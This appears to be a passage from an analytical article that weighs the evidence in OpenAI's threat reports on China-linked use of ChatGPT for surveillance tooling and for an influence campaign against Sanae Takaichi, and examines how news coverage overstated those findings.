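A tool has to exist before anyone can use it, so the fourth claim can't be more likely than the third. For the Qianyue assistant, the evidence of use is the operators' statement that their findings had reached embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI reported no comparable statement about the October tools.

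Sellers in this industry have reason to exaggerate. In a leaked pitch, GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it monitored 9.66 million Twitter users and had identified more than 3,000 main participants in two political controversies. It also named China's security ministry and a military intelligence bureau as users of its technology. The claim about its clients is believable because GoLaxy has publicly listed security and military bodies among its customers. But according to Ohlberg, researchers found that the fake accounts in the company's files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. It would be hard to tell from the pitch alone which claims to believe, and the public has no such pitch for the Qianyue assistant.

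### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI withheld the number of accounts, the code, the prompts and ChatGPT's answers. It also didn't explain how it detected the Peer Review debugging requests, so it's unclear whether an automated system flagged them, an investigator noticed them or another company sent a tip.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since prompts can name bystanders and describing the detection method would help the next user evade detection. But OpenAI published more in other cases. In February 2025, it reported banning "dozens" of accounts linked to a fake employment scheme and credited Meta with a lead in a scam case. In February 2026, it published a redacted, translated excerpt from a scam center's status report. Publishing a few lines of the Qianyue sales text, with redactions, would have given researchers something to search for.

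In another case, outside researchers corrected OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI placed "Stop News", a Russian influence operation, in category 3 of its six-point scale, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered its assessment to category 2 in the October report. Outsiders can't check Peer Review in the same way because so little of the material is public.

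### Who made the tools?

No one appears to have publicly identified the makers of the Qianyue assistant, the probe or the Uyghur inflow warning model, but that is only weak evidence that the tools don't exist. Vendors leave traces on company websites and in procurement records, but Ohlberg notes that military and intelligence units typically don't disclose detailed purchases. A product can also change its name or never reach the market. In the Sponsored Discontent case, by contrast, OpenAI could name a Chinese company because news sites had credited it in the bylines of the planted articles.

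Other research makes tools of this kind more believable but does not confirm the ones OpenAI described. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's 2025 report *The party's AI* includes a chapter on AI surveillance of ethnic minorities. In The Strategist, the institute's commentary site, its researchers wrote that the Chinese government supports work on Uyghur and Tibetan language models for the explicit purpose of monitoring and controlling what people write online in those languages, in China and abroad.

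### The law-enforcement case of February 2026

OpenAI had better evidence about the user it linked to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026. According to OpenAI, this user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and was about to become prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report, which claimed the campaign had started and listed its hashtags.

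Investigators searched for the hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont", an unusual phrase in Japanese. From late October it appeared in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, alongside memes on the themes in the user's report. The campaign reached almost nobody. Of its YouTube videos that investigators found, the most popular had four views.

The user also claimed that teams had created Bluesky accounts in the names of dissidents. Investigators found five accounts that appeared to impersonate one dissident, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. Another prompt described a website that published personal information about dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words formed the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in May 2024.

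The fake obituary is weaker evidence than the hashtag because the user could have learned about it from Voice of America's report. The hashtag was rare and had only just appeared when the user mentioned it. Investigators found no public trace of many other activities the user described, such as operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident. OpenAI wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all" of what the user claimed.

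Outsiders couldn't confirm OpenAI's account of the Qianyue assistant by searching for public posts, because a monitoring tool reads posts without publishing any. A platform's logs may record unusual automated collection, but outsiders can't search those logs. Confirmation would have to come from a platform, a leak, a procurement record or a customer.

### How retellings hardened the findings

Several retellings made OpenAI's findings sound more certain than they were. Metz opened his New York Times article by writing that OpenAI had uncovered evidence that "a Chinese security operation had built" a surveillance tool. OpenAI had described operators who "likely originated in China" and a tool they "claimed" to have used to send reports to the security services. Metz thus presented unidentified operators as a security operation and their code as a finished tool.

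The AI Incident Database's *Incident 939*, an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, describes "an AI system deployed by Chinese state-linked actors", and its title includes the words "Used for Real-Time Monitoring". OpenAI had written that it didn't know whether anyone had deployed the code, though the entry does include the words "alleged" and "reportedly". Among the harmed parties, the entry lists social media users in Latin America and the dissident Cai Xia, who belong to the separate Sponsored Discontent case. It also lists six news reports, but they aren't independent corroboration because all six retell OpenAI's announcement. One of them begins with almost the same sentence as Metz's article.

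In *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, Nover mistakenly gave the tool's name as "Peer Review," which was OpenAI's name for the group of accounts.

News coverage changed the October findings in a similar way. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Chinese had "ordered ChatGPT to develop a software tool" for spotting Uyghurs' travel, but explained in the next paragraph that the user had asked only for a proposal. It added that the user had probably done so to avoid setting off monitoring software, a motive OpenAI's report doesn't mention.

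In the 2026 case, OpenAI described the person as an "individual associated with Chinese law enforcement." CyberScoop and Lyngaas's *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* both used "Chinese law enforcement official" instead. The person may well have been an official, but OpenAI's wording could also describe a contractor.

### Replies from the embassy, Meta and rights groups

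Asked by CNN about the October findings, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China." Lyngaas and Sciutto reported that Liu also said China was building its own system of AI governance, with laws on algorithms, generative AI and data security. The embassy has a point in that OpenAI published little that others can check. But the denial does little to weaken the findings, because the quoted statement didn't address the probe or the Uyghur proposal, and an embassy would probably say the same thing whether or not the findings were true.

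Meta responded in February to the finding that the code referred to its Llama model. According to Bloomberg's report in The Star, the company said that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including models made in China, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones. Meta had a reputation to protect, since some China hawks in the United States were criticizing it for giving its models away, but the cases support its point. The Peer Review operator also mentioned Qwen and DeepSeek, and the user in the 2026 case claimed that police teams had tried both. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, concluded that the Chinese military and defense industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools on a mix of foreign and Chinese models. Llama may still have helped the developers, even though they had alternatives.

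Uyghur organizations treated the October report as a warning. The World Uyghur Congress, which represents Uyghurs in exile, covered it in a weekly brief, and ANI's *China's tech tyranny unveiled* relayed the description of the findings as "alarming evidence". The Uyghur Human Rights Project's news digest, *The Uyghur Reader*, passed on CNN's story. Both groups know the history of surveillance in Xinjiang well, so they have good reason to take the proposal seriously, but neither the brief nor the digest contained new evidence that anyone had built the system.

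People who have been harassed can contribute more to the 2026 case. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* says the report confirms what overseas dissidents such as "Teacher Li", who runs a widely read X account, had experienced for years. Their experience is evidence, independent of OpenAI, that harassment occurred. But the statement also presents the user's figures, such as 300 operators in one province, as fact.

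Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, told Lyngaas that the 2026 report "clearly demonstrates" China's use of AI in information operations. His interpretation of the findings carries weight, but he was responding to OpenAI's evidence rather than adding his own.

### What does a ban achieve?

Banning a user from ChatGPT doesn't disable a tool that runs on a local model, and refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop an operation. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, probably with locally run Chinese models. The user still had the account at that point, and investigators learned of the hashtags only because the user came back. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, it might not have obtained that evidence.

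Losing ChatGPT may still slow a small team down, but how much depends on how useful it was. In October, OpenAI judged that the hackers it had banned gained efficiency but no new capabilities. If the same was true of the people working on monitoring tools, the bans probably did little more than slow them down.

OpenAI argues that exposing operations and sharing its findings act as a "force multiplier" because they help others respond. In one case, possibly linked to North Korea, it found web addresses for previously unknown malicious files and submitted them to a scanning service. Several security vendors now detect the files. In another, it shared its findings on a scam network with other companies, and Meta traced the activity to what appeared to be a new scam compound in Cambodia. Publicity may also change how operations behave. VIGINUM found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images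 after Meta and OpenAI wrote about it, although the operation continued.

In the first two cases, OpenAI had information that other companies could act on, but it published nothing similar for the monitoring tools. X or Facebook could use a list of accounts or servers that collect posts. OpenAI may have shared such information privately, but neither report mentions it. A general description is more useful to researchers and to the people such a tool would watch. For example, someone organizing a Uyghur rally could use it to decide how much to announce in public.

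Publicity also helps people avoid detection. As the idea spread online that long dashes are a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out.

### OpenAI's interest in the findings

OpenAI uses the reports to promote what it calls "democratic AI". The February 2025 report links this idea to the company's Economic Blueprint, policy proposals it published in January. The October report cites its submission to the White House for the US AI Action Plan and defines democratic AI as "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". In the months before the February report, OpenAI also warned US politicians about the economic and security threat from Chinese-built AI, according to a Bloomberg article in The Star. DeepSeek had just become a serious competitor, and the February report's first case study was Peer Review.

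OpenAI had a more direct stake in June 2026, when it reported on China-linked accounts that criticized American data centers, which it needs for its business. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted in its headline that the campaign "used facts that happen to be true".

CNN's Lyngaas and Sciutto reported that OpenAI didn't directly answer when asked whether it knew of US military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking. The company referred them to its policy on using AI in support of democracy. Its response isn't evidence that the agencies do so, but it leaves readers unable to compare what OpenAI reports about Chinese users with what it permits the US government to do.

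A company with these interests has reason to look hard for Chinese misuse and to feature it prominently. It can also choose how to present what it finds. The October report's summary calls the China cases a "rare snapshot", a phrase that makes them sound valuable and that CNN quoted. The section on the cases calls them a "limited snapshot".

Even so, several things suggest that OpenAI didn't invent the accounts. Other companies investigate some of the same groups and could expose a fabrication. Nimmo also has a reputation to protect. According to OpenAI, he led investigations at the research company Graphika and threat intelligence at Meta. The reports also contain details that weaken the political message or embarrass the company, which OpenAI would have had little reason to include if it had made up the cases for effect. It acknowledged that ChatGPT had helped with the surveillance code,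 that it couldn't verify the tools and that the October users seemed to be acting as individuals.

The reports are more reliable on what users typed than on how common their requests are. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and hasn't released figures that would show how often Chinese officials or contractors make these requests, or whether other governments make them too.
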